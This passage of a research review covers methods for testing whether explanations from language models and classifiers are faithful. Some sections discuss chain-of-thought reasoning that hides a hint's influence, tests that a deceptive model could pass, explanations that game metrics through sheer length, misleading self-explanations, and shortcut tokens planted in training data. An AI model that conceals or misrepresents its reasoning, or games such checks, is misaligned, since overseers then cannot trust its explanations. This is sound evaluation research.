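All four methods became less accurate as contexts grew from about 40 tokens to several hundred. With two long passages, occlusion and integrated gradients favoured the later one, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one, even after the researchers swapped the passages. The models may rely more on text in certain positions, but the methods' disagreement suggests that they also contribute to this bias. Sun and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer and tested models with at most about 7 billion parameters.

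### Replacements written by another model

Deleting or zeroing words leaves damaged text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, instead had a second language model, the editor, write fluent replacements. They trained it to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label. The test then works as follows:

1. Mask the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest.
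2. Ask the editor to fill the gaps so that the text fits a different label.
3. Run the original model on the new text and check whether its prediction changes.
4. If it doesn't, mask another 10% and try again, stopping at 50%.

The fewer tokens the editor needs to replace, the better the attribution. To check whether the new texts looked normal to the model, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted how many were less probable than 99% of the original sentences. About 1% of ordinary sentences would fail this check. The table gives failure rates for SST-2 sentences on Gemma-2b, a model with about 2 billion parameters, with ranges over three attribution methods:

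| How the words change | General instruction-tuned model | Model fine-tuned on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Editor fills the gaps (three editors) | 1–11% | 0–2% |
| Deletion | 20–81% | 0–2% |
| Hidden from attention | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Mask token | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 97–100% | 1–2% |

The general model rated the editor's texts as far more normal than the damaged ones. The low rates for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take them as evidence that the model tolerates damaged text, but they note that fine-tuning weakens the general language knowledge a model needs to recognise odd text. The check may therefore have stopped working for the fine-tuned model.

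On the general model, the three editors produced similar rankings of the attribution methods, while the other ways of changing words produced inconsistent ones. This supports using an editor, though the rankings may be similar partly because the editors were trained the same way.

The differences between attribution methods were modest. With one of the editors, flipping the fine-tuned model's prediction on SST-2 required changing 33.4% of tokens with the best method, which uses gradients, and 44.6% with random scores. On the general model, the best method was a form of occlusion, which required changing 40.8% of tokens, compared with 44.8% for random scores. On AG-News, no method consistently beat random scores on the general model. Predictions that never flip are counted as 50%, which shrinks the differences between methods when there are many of them.

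Fluent replacements also create a new way for an unfaithful explanation to score well. If the editor changes "The plot is dull" to "The plot isn't dull", the prediction may flip although "dull" is still there. An explanation that ranked "is" highest would then score very well, even if the model had relied on "dull" to classify the original sentence. The flip wouldn't show that the model relied on the old text, only that new text in that position can change the output. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may flip predictions by exploiting the model's shortcuts.

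They tested only classification, where the alternative label is easy to specify. For a summary or a free-form answer, a tester would first have to choose a target answer for the editor and decide how different a new wording must be to count as a changed answer.

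## How are explanations that a model writes itself tested?

Attribution methods produce scores, which a tester can turn directly into a list of words to remove. A chat model usually explains itself in sentences, such as "The reviewer calls the plot dull, so the review is negative". The tester has to interpret such a self-explanation as a specific claim about the model before testing it. The easiest way to avoid this step is to ask the model for an explanation that a removal test can use without interpretation.

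### Hiding the words the model lists

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, did this with five open chat models: two sizes of Llama 2, two sizes of Falcon, and Mistral. For a film review, their test works as follows:

1. Ask the model for the sentiment. It may answer "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "unknown", and the prompt warns that some words may be redacted.
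2. Ask it to list the most important words, chosen so that the sentiment is impossible to determine without them.
3. Replace those words with the placeholder "REDACTED".
4. Put the question from step 1 to the model again, in a new chat session, with the redacted review.

The explanation counts as faithful if the model can no longer classify the review. The test uses a new session because a model that can see the earlier request might adjust its answer to fit it.

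This design needs no confidence scores. ChatGPT sometimes refused to rate reviews with missing words, which was a problem for Huang and colleagues. Madsen and colleagues used this behavior as their signal by offering "unknown" as an answer. Each explanation either passes or fails, so only the average over many texts is informative.

They also tested two other forms of explanation. In one, the model itself redacts the text. In the other, it writes a counterfactual, an edited version of the text meant to get the opposite answer. This explanation passes if the model gives that answer in a new session. For example, a model that rejected a job applicant changed "Bachelor in Biology" to "BSc in CS" in the résumé, and then accepted the edited version.

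No model explained itself reliably across tasks. On film reviews, the most faithful explanations were counterfactuals for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redactions for the larger Falcon model. The largest Llama 2 model wrote faithful counterfactuals only for film reviews, and its word lists were faithful only on a set of simple story questions and a task of judging whether one text follows from another. Rewording the prompts hardly changed its results. *Mind the Gap* tested two kinds of self-explanation, quoted words and counterfactuals, on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Both kinds mostly matched human judgement, but the study likewise found a gap between the reasoning people perceived and the model's actual reasoning.

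Passing the check is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model can hide or change as much text as it likes. A model that redacted the whole review would pass every time. Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen, but a list of twenty words is still more likely to pass than a list of three, and the check does not compare the list with the same number of random words. Counterfactuals have a similar problem. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a trade-off between changing the answer and keeping the edit small. When not asked to keep edits small, models changed the answer with rewrites so drastic that they revealed little about what the original answer depended on.

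The placeholder could also affect the answer. Madsen and colleagues argue that it does not, because redacting the words on a model's list gave similar results to having the model redact the text itself, and a text that the model redacted should be familiar to it. But both versions contain the same placeholder, so a model that tended to answer "unknown" whenever it saw several placeholders would also give similar results on both.

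### Evidence in one language, explanation in another

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, used quoted evidence to test whether the language of an explanation affects its faithfulness. Companies often have a model process a message in another language, such as Hindi, and explain its decision in English for the staff who review it. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models gave an answer, quoted words from the input as evidence, and wrote a short explanation. The inputs were in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali, and the explanation was either in the same language or in English. The quoted evidence was always in the input language.

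They measured comprehensiveness as the share of answers that changed when they masked the evidence, and sufficiency as the share that stayed the same when they masked everything else. Higher is therefore better for both, unlike in the original definition of sufficiency. These are the results for Qwen with Hindi inputs:

| Task | Comprehensiveness, explained in Hindi | Explained in English | Sufficiency, explained in Hindi | Explained in English |
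|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.719 | 0.461 | 0.253 | 0.387 |
| FEVER (does the evidence support a claim?) | 0.579 | 0.101 | 0.334 | 0.612 |
| HateXplain (is a post hateful?) | 0.616 | 0.567 | 0.312 | 0.361 |

Switching to English lowered comprehensiveness and raised sufficiency in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, although accuracy never changed by more than 0.01. On e-SNLI and FEVER, the evidence also often matched human annotations better.

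Banerjee and colleagues conclude that asking the model to explain itself in English leads it to quote evidence that reads like a neat summary but isn't what the answer depended on. In one example, the model reads that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella, and has to judge whether she used an umbrella because of the rain. When it explained itself in Hindi, it quoted both the rain and the umbrella, and masking them changed its answer. In English it quoted only the rain, and masking that didn't change the answer.

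The pattern could also arise if masking changed the answer in a fixed share of cases, whichever words the tester masked. If that share is 60%, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.4. If it drops to 40%, comprehensiveness falls and sufficiency rises, although the evidence is no better or worse. The two scores would add up to 1, and in the published results they add up to between 0.81 and 1.06 in 51 of 54 cases. So part of the English instruction's effect may have been to make the models' answers harder to change. This can't easily explain the FEVER result for Hindi, where the sum fell from 0.91 to 0.71. Masking random words of the same length, as ICE does, would help separate this effect from a change in the quality of the evidence.

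### Adding a word and looking for it in the explanation

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova et al., 2023) tests explanations written in ordinary sentences by adding a word to the input, instead of removing one as a deletion test does. If the added word changes the model's answer, the new explanation should mention that word.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness*, give two examples from a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. In the first, a text describes a teacher warning students in a museum, and the model has to say whether it follows that she wants them to enjoy a field trip. The model judged that the text left this open. Adding "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed its answer to "contradiction", and its explanation passed the test because it mentioned the added word. In the second, a man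 sweeps the ground while someone enters a building. Changing "building" to "greyish building" raised the probability that the man is outdoors from 0.2% to 93.8%, but the explanation failed because it mentioned only the sweeping.

A year earlier, *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) had pointed out two flaws in this test. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the entire input as its explanation, because the explanation then always includes the added word. The test also counts only changes in the top answer, so it treats a shift from 49% to 51% as an effect but ignores a shift from 1% to 49%.

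Their alternative, the Correlational Counterfactual Test or CCT, measures the size of each shift by the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × Σ | p_before(c) − p_after(c) |, summed over the possible answers *c*

The TVD for "greyish" is 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. The CCT score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the TVD and whether the explanation mentions the added word. Explanations score well if they mention the added words that change the prediction a lot and leave out those that change it little.

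Siegel and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs, after another model had filtered out the least sensible ones. These are the results for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, when it answered before explaining:

| Dataset | Share of answer-changing words that the explanation omits (lower is better) | CCT (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA (multiple-choice common-sense questions) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
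| ComVE (which sentence defies common sense?) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The original test ranks the ECQA explanations as the most faithful, but the CCT ranks them as the least. The explanations tended to be long and to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned most of the added words whether those words had any effect or not.

### How the length of an explanation affects its score

The CCT needs the probability of each answer. To avoid this requirement, the 2025 study introduced the phi-CCT, which correlates whether the added word changed the top answer with whether the explanation mentions that word. Across the experiments, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in CCT scores, while the original insertion test accounted for 9%.

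Siegel and colleagues also proved that a model can get a perfect score on the original test even if its mentions are unrelated to which words mattered. On the CCT and the phi-CCT, such a model's expected score is at most zero. They note that the redaction test of Madsen and colleagues can be gamed in the same way as the original insertion test, because it doesn't limit the number of words.

Wordiness still affects the phi-CCT, though, and the direction depends on how often the added words change the answer. In this invented example, one set of explanations is long and the other is short:

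| | Long explanations | Short explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mention words that changed the answer | 90% | 40% |
| Mention words that didn't | 30% | 2% |
| phi-CCT if half of the added words change the answer | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| phi-CCT if 1 in 21 does | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The explanations are the same in the last two rows, but the ranking reverses. When few words matter, a long explanation mentions mostly irrelevant words, which lowers the correlation. Random insertions rarely change an answer, so in practice the phi-CCT tends to give shorter explanations higher scores.

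Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed another score, F-AUROC. The tester asks the same model for explanations of different lengths and plots the share of important words they mention against the share of unimportant words they mention. The score is the area under this curve, which is 0.5 for uninformative explanations and 1 for perfect ones. If both sets in the example came from one model, its F-AUROC would be 0.85, no matter how rarely the added words changed the answer.

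They ran these tests on 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Larger and more capable models scored higher on all the metrics, most clearly on F-AUROC. But models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and were imitating explanations written by people, often did about as well as instruction-trained models of the same size, after allowing for the length of the explanations. Siegel and colleagues suggest that if a problem has one natural solution and the model is good enough to find it, an explanation that merely sounds right to people will also describe what the model did. High scores on such problems are therefore little evidence that a model's explanations are faithful when its real reason is one that people would object to.

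The insertion tests can also miss reasons that the model uses. If the text already contains a good reason for the answer, adding another hardly changes the prediction, even if the model uses both. The tests also count a word as mentioned when the explanation calls it irrelevant, but not when the explanation uses a synonym. And a changed answer doesn't always mean that the model treated the new word as a reason. A random adjective may change an answer only because the model is sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and it isn't clear what a faithful explanation should mention in that case. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that faithfulness tests rarely measure this sensitivity separately.

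### Tampering with a chain of thought

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so a tester can edit the explanation itself and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) used four such edits in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*:

| Test | What the tester does | Result that counts against the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short and asks for the answer | The answer stays the same |
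| Adding mistakes | Has a language model insert an error, then lets the tested model continue from there | The answer stays the same |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the beginning, then lets the model continue | The answer changes |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with rows of dots | The answer stays the same |

In the paraphrasing test, unlike the others, a changed answer counts against the explanation's faithfulness. If the same reasoning in different words leads to a different answer, the answer depended on something other than the reasoning's meaning.

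These edits test what Siegel and colleagues call causal faithfulness, which is whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. Explanatory faithfulness is whether the text correctly describes how the model reached its answer. An explanation written after the answer can't have caused it but may still correctly describe how the model reached it. Similarly, a model that can solve an easy sum in one step may write out correct working that it doesn't need. That working would fail the early-answering test, although it may fairly describe the calculation.

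Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that an unchanged answer may just mean that the model relied on the question, since Lanham and colleagues found that writing out the reasoning improved accuracy only slightly. Tests that add mistakes to the reasoning also give ambiguous results. If the reasoning contains "1 × 2 × 3 = 8" and the model still answers 6, it may have ignored the reasoning or read it and corrected the error. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model could treat such an error as a typo.

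*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tests a model's explanations by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A and its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the paper counts the reasoning as unfaithful. Parcalabescu and Frank object that the model may not detect the hint's influence on its answer, in which case we shouldn't expect its reasoning to mention the hint.

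### Self-consistency or inner workings?

Parcalabescu and Frank also object more generally that all these tests compare a model's outputs with each other, and that none examines how the model computed its answer. They argue that the tests therefore measure self-consistency. An explanation has to be consistent with the model's behaviour to be faithful, but consistency alone isn't enough. Training could have made a network's answers and explanations fit together even if completely different parts of the network produce them. A model trained to deceive could pass the tests for the same reason.

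They were also the first to run the existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks. The tests gave different results for the same models and data, so they can't all be good measures of the same property. This is a problem even for people who reject the general objection.

Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how the model uses the input when it answers and when it explains its answer. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer, then does the same for every word of the explanation and combines the results. The score is higher when the two patterns match more closely. If "dull" contributed most to the answer "negative" but the explanation depended mostly on "plot", the score would be low.

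CC-SHAP gives a graded score and needs no specially written edits or judgement about whether an explanation mentions something. Chat models scored higher than the base models they came from. The insertion test agreed with CC-SHAP better than the other existing tests did. Parcalabescu and Frank present CC-SHAP only as a small step towards measuring faithfulness, and still call it a measure of self-consistency.

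Computing Shapley values means running the model with many words masked, so CC-SHAP also has the problem of out-of-distribution inputs. Nor does it check the explanation's meaning. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) make this criticism of attribution-based tests in general, in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* and their conference slides. For example, if a model answers "negative" and explains, "The plot is dull, so the review is positive", the explanation could still score well by drawing on the same input words as the answer.

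One reply to the objection is that it would also rule out comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of faithfulness, even for a simple classifier, because they too use only inputs and outputs. Such tests depend on what Jacovi and Goldberg called the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Someone who rejects this assumption has to look inside the model to test faithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that the assumption is hard to apply to language models, whose answers can vary between runs.

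Madsen and colleagues accept the term "self-consistency check" but regard such checks as a way of measuring faithfulness. They argue that a model needs no insight into itself for its explanations to match its behaviour, as long as it imitates people well enough both when it answers and when it explains. To Parcalabescu and Frank, such explanations would be consistent without being faithful. The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for, since consistency can satisfy someone who wants to know how a model will behave but not someone worried about a hidden mechanism.

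Parcalabescu and Frank also suggested that using answer probabilities brings the CCT closer to a real test of faithfulness. Later results from Siegel and colleagues are evidence against this, since the phi-CCT gives nearly the same scores without those probabilities.

No internal measurement can yet replace tests of a model's behaviour, though better tools may change that. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours of language models and ran experiments to find which prompt edits changed them. They then had AI agents predict the results. Agents with interpretability tools that read the model's internal activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

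### Sufficient for which inputs?

Selected words are sufficient if other inputs containing them would lead to the same output. Nguyen and colleagues extend this idea to explanations of any kind. They count a written explanation as sufficient if the model's output for the original input matches its average output over other inputs that could have received the same explanation.

The result depends on which other inputs the tester considers likely. Suppose a model explains a negative verdict with "The reviewer calls the plot dull". Nearly all ordinary reviews that fit this explanation might get the same verdict. But if the reviews came from critics who often dismiss the plot and then praise the acting, many would get a positive verdict, and the same explanation would be insufficient.

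Nguyen and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Whenever a model's output can vary among the inputs that fit an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another. It looks sufficient if the distribution favours inputs that produce the original output, and insufficient if it favours inputs that don't. This would also explain how ICE's two operators could produce opposite results on Llama 3.2.

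A tester therefore has to choose a distribution, and Nguyen and colleagues let the model choose it. Their metric, self-consistent sufficiency or SCSuff, works as follows:

1. The model answers a question about an input.
2. It writes an explanation of the answer.
3. Given the explanation, it writes alternative inputs that the explanation would also fit.
4. It answers the question for each alternative input.
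5. The tester compares these outputs with the original output.

Nguyen and colleagues call this a favourable setting because the alternatives reflect the model's own interpretation of the explanation, but they still found that explanations were generally insufficient. The scores were only weakly related to the model's size, its accuracy or the uncertainty of its output. SCSuff scores agreed with tests based on hints and similar edits where such tests were possible. Unlike those tests, SCSuff doesn't require the tester to guess in advance what might have influenced the model. The researchers could also use the model's internal activations to predict which explanations would get the highest and lowest scores.

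Because the setting favours the explanation, a low score is more informative than a high one. If the outputs vary even over inputs that the model wrote to fit its own explanation, the explanation has left out something important. A high score could arise because the model wrote near copies of the original input. Long explanations also have an advantage, since one that repeats the whole input fits only that input and is sufficient under any distribution. An explanation that just reveals the answer could also score high, because the model could then write alternatives that lead to the same answer. This resembles the encoding problem that Nguyen and Ranganath had studied with Puli in explanations made of selected words.

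### Predicting the model's next answer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Suppose a model decides that a patient probably has heart disease and explains why. The observer then predicts the model's answer for a second patient who differs only in age. If age was decisive, a faithful explanation should reveal that and make the prediction easier.

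Other language models act as observers. Each makes one prediction after seeing only the model's original answer and another after also seeing the explanation. The improvement in accuracy is then divided by the largest improvement possible, which gives the normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 75% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the NSG is 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%. A score of 100% means that the explanations make every prediction correct, 0% means that they don't help, and a negative score means that they make the predictions less accurate.

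The choice of similar cases matters greatly. Earlier researchers often created them by inserting random words or having a language model write them, which can produce nonsense. Matton, Ness and colleagues test whole concepts instead of single words, but when Mayne and colleagues applied that method to records of breast cancer patients, some of the results were medically inconsistent. A case can also be too different from the original. If a model's explanation is that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, predicting how the model will compare a pea with a dollar bill mostly requires knowing how heavy it would estimate a dollar bill to be.

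Mayne and colleagues avoided invented variations by using 7,000 pairs of real cases from seven datasets, including medical records, staff records, census data and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two features. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using five observer models.

Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for an NSG of 11 to 37%. The average NSG for a dataset ranged from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on a diabetes dataset, and some combinations of model and dataset showed no gain or a loss. NSG falls short of 100% partly because the tested models' answers are somewhat random, which no explanation could change. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% with its explanations.

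Between 5 and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading them. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that it preferred not to take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved. Such cases were not typical. In the income task, education and occupation were most often linked to misleading explanations, while sex, race and age made no difference.

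A gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the model has described its own reasoning, since any sensible explanation might help an observer. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer:

| Family of the tested model | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
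| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better than another model's in every family, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. The differences are statistically clear but small. Explanations from a model given no information about the tested model except its answer provided 88 to 95% of the gain. Most of the NSG therefore reflects sound reasoning about the case, as Siegel and colleagues had suspected of their own high scores.

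The evidence is mixed on whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. NSG rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the commercial models. Siegel and colleagues found a clear rise, Nguyen and colleagues found only a weak relationship, and Parcalabescu and Frank could neither detect a relationship nor rule one out. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very small models explain themselves badly, and that size stops mattering once a model is moderately capable. That would explain some of the differences between these results, though the tests also measure different things.

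### Tests that run out of failures

Mayne and colleagues developed NSG partly because they expect older tests to stop working as models improve. A hint test is informative only when the hint changes the model's answer. If a better model ignores the hint, the tester learns nothing about how it would explain an answer that a hint had influenced. Tests that look for errors in a model's reasoning have the same problem once errors become rare. They call this the vanishing signal problem, and they quote Anthropic's statement in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

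NSG doesn't depend on the model making mistakes, because even a perfect model should give different answers to patients who differ in relevant ways, and observers can try to predict those answers. But NSG can become unreliable when observers already predict well without an explanation. If they are right 98% of the time, a gain of one percentage point counts as an NSG of 50%, and a few lucky predictions can produce that. As the observer models improve, testers will need harder cases.

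The claim that the older signals "inevitably disappear" is also stronger than the evidence supports. A model that resists a crude hint may still respond to a subtler one, and testers can look for new weaknesses. Hint tests also address whether explanations are faithful when a model might conceal its reasoning, a question NSG mostly leaves open. The models in the NSG experiments had no clear reason to hide how they reached their answers, and Mayne and colleagues say it is still unknown how faithfulness in such harmless settings relates to faithfulness in settings where a model might do so.

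## How often does a metric prefer the faithful explanation?

To test a faithfulness metric, researchers can take two explanations of the same prediction, one known to be more faithful than the other, and check which gets the better score. Such pairs are hard to find because people need these metrics when they can't easily tell which explanation is more faithful.

### Real attributions against random numbers

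Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity, the probability that a metric prefers the more faithful explanation of a pair. For a metric F and two explanations u and v of the same prediction:

D(F) = P( F scores u as more faithful than v | u is more faithful than v )

The score is the share of pairs in which the metric picks u. A metric that picked at random and never tied would score 50%.

They couldn't be certain which of two explanations was more faithful, so they built pairs in which u was very probably more faithful than v. They took u from LIME, occlusion or one of four gradient methods, and made v by giving every word a random importance score between 0 and 1. They proved that if u is more faithful with probability above 1 − ε, the measured diagnosticity is within ε of the true value.

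The table shows averages over three datasets, with 8,000 pairs for each dataset and classifier. The CNN is a convolutional network, an older and smaller type of model than BERT.

| Metric | BERT | CNN | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation as words return, least important first | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
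| Correlation with single-word removals | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Fraction of words removed before a flip | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Class flips without the top word | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which had the highest averages and needed few model runs. But even these metrics failed to prefer a real attribution to random numbers about a quarter of the time. A single explanation's score is therefore weak evidence, although an average over many texts can be much more reliable.

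The flip metric scores only 8% in the last row because most pairs tie, and a tie counts as a failure. Ties are common because the metric records only whether the prediction flips, and removing one word rarely flips it. The other 92% is therefore mostly ties, not wins for the random numbers. For RoBERTa, Zhou and Shah found flip rates of 25.5% for LIME and 3.4% for random words. If these flips were independent, LIME would win 25% of pairs, lose 3% and tie in the rest. The metric's diagnosticity would be only 25%, although LIME would win 91% of the pairs that didn't tie.

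The other figures may overstate how well the metrics work, because explanations are easy to tell apart from random numbers. A metric that can distinguish LIME from noise may still fail to distinguish LIME from integrated gradients. *Double Trouble* also found that methods have an advantage when they remove words the same way the metric does, and this may have helped LIME and occlusion, which were used in a third of the pairs.

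No one knows how small ε is, either. In most of ICE's tests on BERT, no attribution did significantly better than random words, though the short texts made significance hard to reach. If ε were 0.2, a measured diagnosticity of 76.7% would be compatible with a true value anywhere from 57% to 97%.

### From BERT to larger language models

In June 2026, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* cited this comparison as its reason for using comprehensiveness and sufficiency on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The comparison only weakly supports that choice. Chan and colleagues trained their classifiers for each task, and even the worse of the two did well on film reviews, while the pruning study used general models and prompts without worked examples. Before pruning, Llama 2 classified 49.4% of the SST-2 reviews correctly, about what guessing would give, so it may have been giving a default answer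 regardless of the text.

The study computed importance scores for the words in the task prompt as well as those in the review, so a removal step could delete part of the instructions. A fine-tuned classifier without a prompt doesn't have this problem.

Diagnosticity can differ greatly between versions of the same metric. Zhao and Aletras measured 0.394 for a normalised form of comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency, about half of what Chan and colleagues found. Their soft versions scored higher in 16 of 18 comparisons, but averaged only 0.529 and 0.462. Ties may have lowered these figures too, since the formulas set any rise in the prediction to zero. The results also varied more between tasks than between attribution methods, so a metric that works on one task may not work on another.

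ICE offers more direct evidence about language models, because its win rate is nearly the same as diagnosticity measured against a random explanation. In its main English experiments, attention explanations scored better than random words on the deletion test 64% of the time on average. A win rate this low could reflect a weakness in the metric or unfaithful explanations, and researchers can't tell which without independent evidence of what the model relied on.

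### Shortcuts planted in the training data

One way to know what a model relies on is to train it to rely on something specific. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added examples containing invented tokens to the training data of text classifiers. In the simplest version, texts containing the token "#0" always had one label and texts containing "#1" always had the other. In a harder version, these tokens determined the label only if a third token was also present. In another, the label depended on the order in which "#0" and "#1" appeared. For the two harder versions, they also put single shortcut tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that one token alone did not determine the label.

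The classifiers learned the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, they were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data were 50% accurate. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the predictions, so a faithful attribution should rank those tokens highest.

The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, as a range over three datasets and three types of shortcut. For LIME and integrated gradients, it uses one of the better settings.

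| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, length of the gradient vector | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradients, average of the vector's components | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The first two rows use the same gradients but combine them differently. A gradient method computes a vector of numbers for each word. Averaging those numbers lets positive and negative values cancel out, whereas taking the vector's length preserves their size. Two papers that both report results for "gradients" may therefore be evaluating very different explanations.

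The results also depended on the type of shortcut. On the LSTM, gradient × input always found a single planted token, but when the label depended on two tokens, it found only 35% of them in long film reviews. Bastings and colleagues conclude that success on the simplest shortcut doesn't show that a method will find others.

They used the shortcuts to compare attribution methods, but the same classifiers could test a deletion metric, which should give better scores to methods that find the planted tokens. It may not, because gradients did best on BERT in their comparison, yet plain gradients had the lowest comprehensiveness of any real method in Zhou and Shah's experiments. The two studies used different classifiers and may have summarised the gradients differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Planted tokens are also unusually clear evidence because they fully determine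 the label, while real classifiers combine many weaker clues.

For language models, the closest equivalent is Sun and colleagues' test, which uses passages that contradict the model's memory. When they supplied two passages with conflicting answers, the top five scores from MechLight removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about which passage the model had used, and those from occlusion removed 17.9%. Integrated gradients and attention again did worse, although they did well on removal tests. Sun and colleagues still see a possible link between the two kinds of test, because occlusion tends to do well on both.

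### When metrics disagree

Diagnosticity assumes that one explanation is simply more faithful than another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* challenges this with a small model that outputs 1.00 when all four of its features are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The table compares three attributions, with values rescaled to probabilities. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the drops an attribution predicts and the actual drops, here for single removals. The other two measures use the top two features.

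| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each attribution is best on one measure. Removing either feature 3 or feature 4 hardly changes the output, but removing both reduces it to 0.05. The first attribution perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features are almost useless on their own.

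None of these measurements is wrong. The paper argues that importance scores are ambiguous claims about the model, and that each metric tests a different interpretation of them. If so, a metric can have low diagnosticity because the test pairs were built around a different interpretation from the one it tests.

Suppose a loan applicant's short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise their risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.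 Whether the notice lists the right reasons depends on whether it is meant to divide up responsibility or help the applicant find useful corrections.

Metrics for image explanations also give inconsistent results. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) compared metrics on eight datasets and found mostly low correlations between them. It concludes that the metrics seem to measure different properties, as a smaller study by Tomsett and colleagues had found in 2020.

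Scores from versions of the same metric that filled removed pixels differently correlated more strongly, between 0.54 and 0.92 on ImageNet. Gevaert and colleagues calculated each correlation across images for one attribution method at a time, then averaged over methods. Two versions can give good scores to the same images and still rank the methods differently, so this result is consistent with Picard and colleagues' finding that the fill greatly changed deletion rankings. Some of the correlation may also come from the images, because some predictions are easier to disrupt than others, whatever the explanation.

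Most metrics also ranked the methods inconsistently from one image to the next, and results changed between datasets. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP, which needs more compute than DeepLIFT, beat it on 60 to 80% of images by most metrics. On handwritten digits, DeepLIFT won on most images by almost all metrics.

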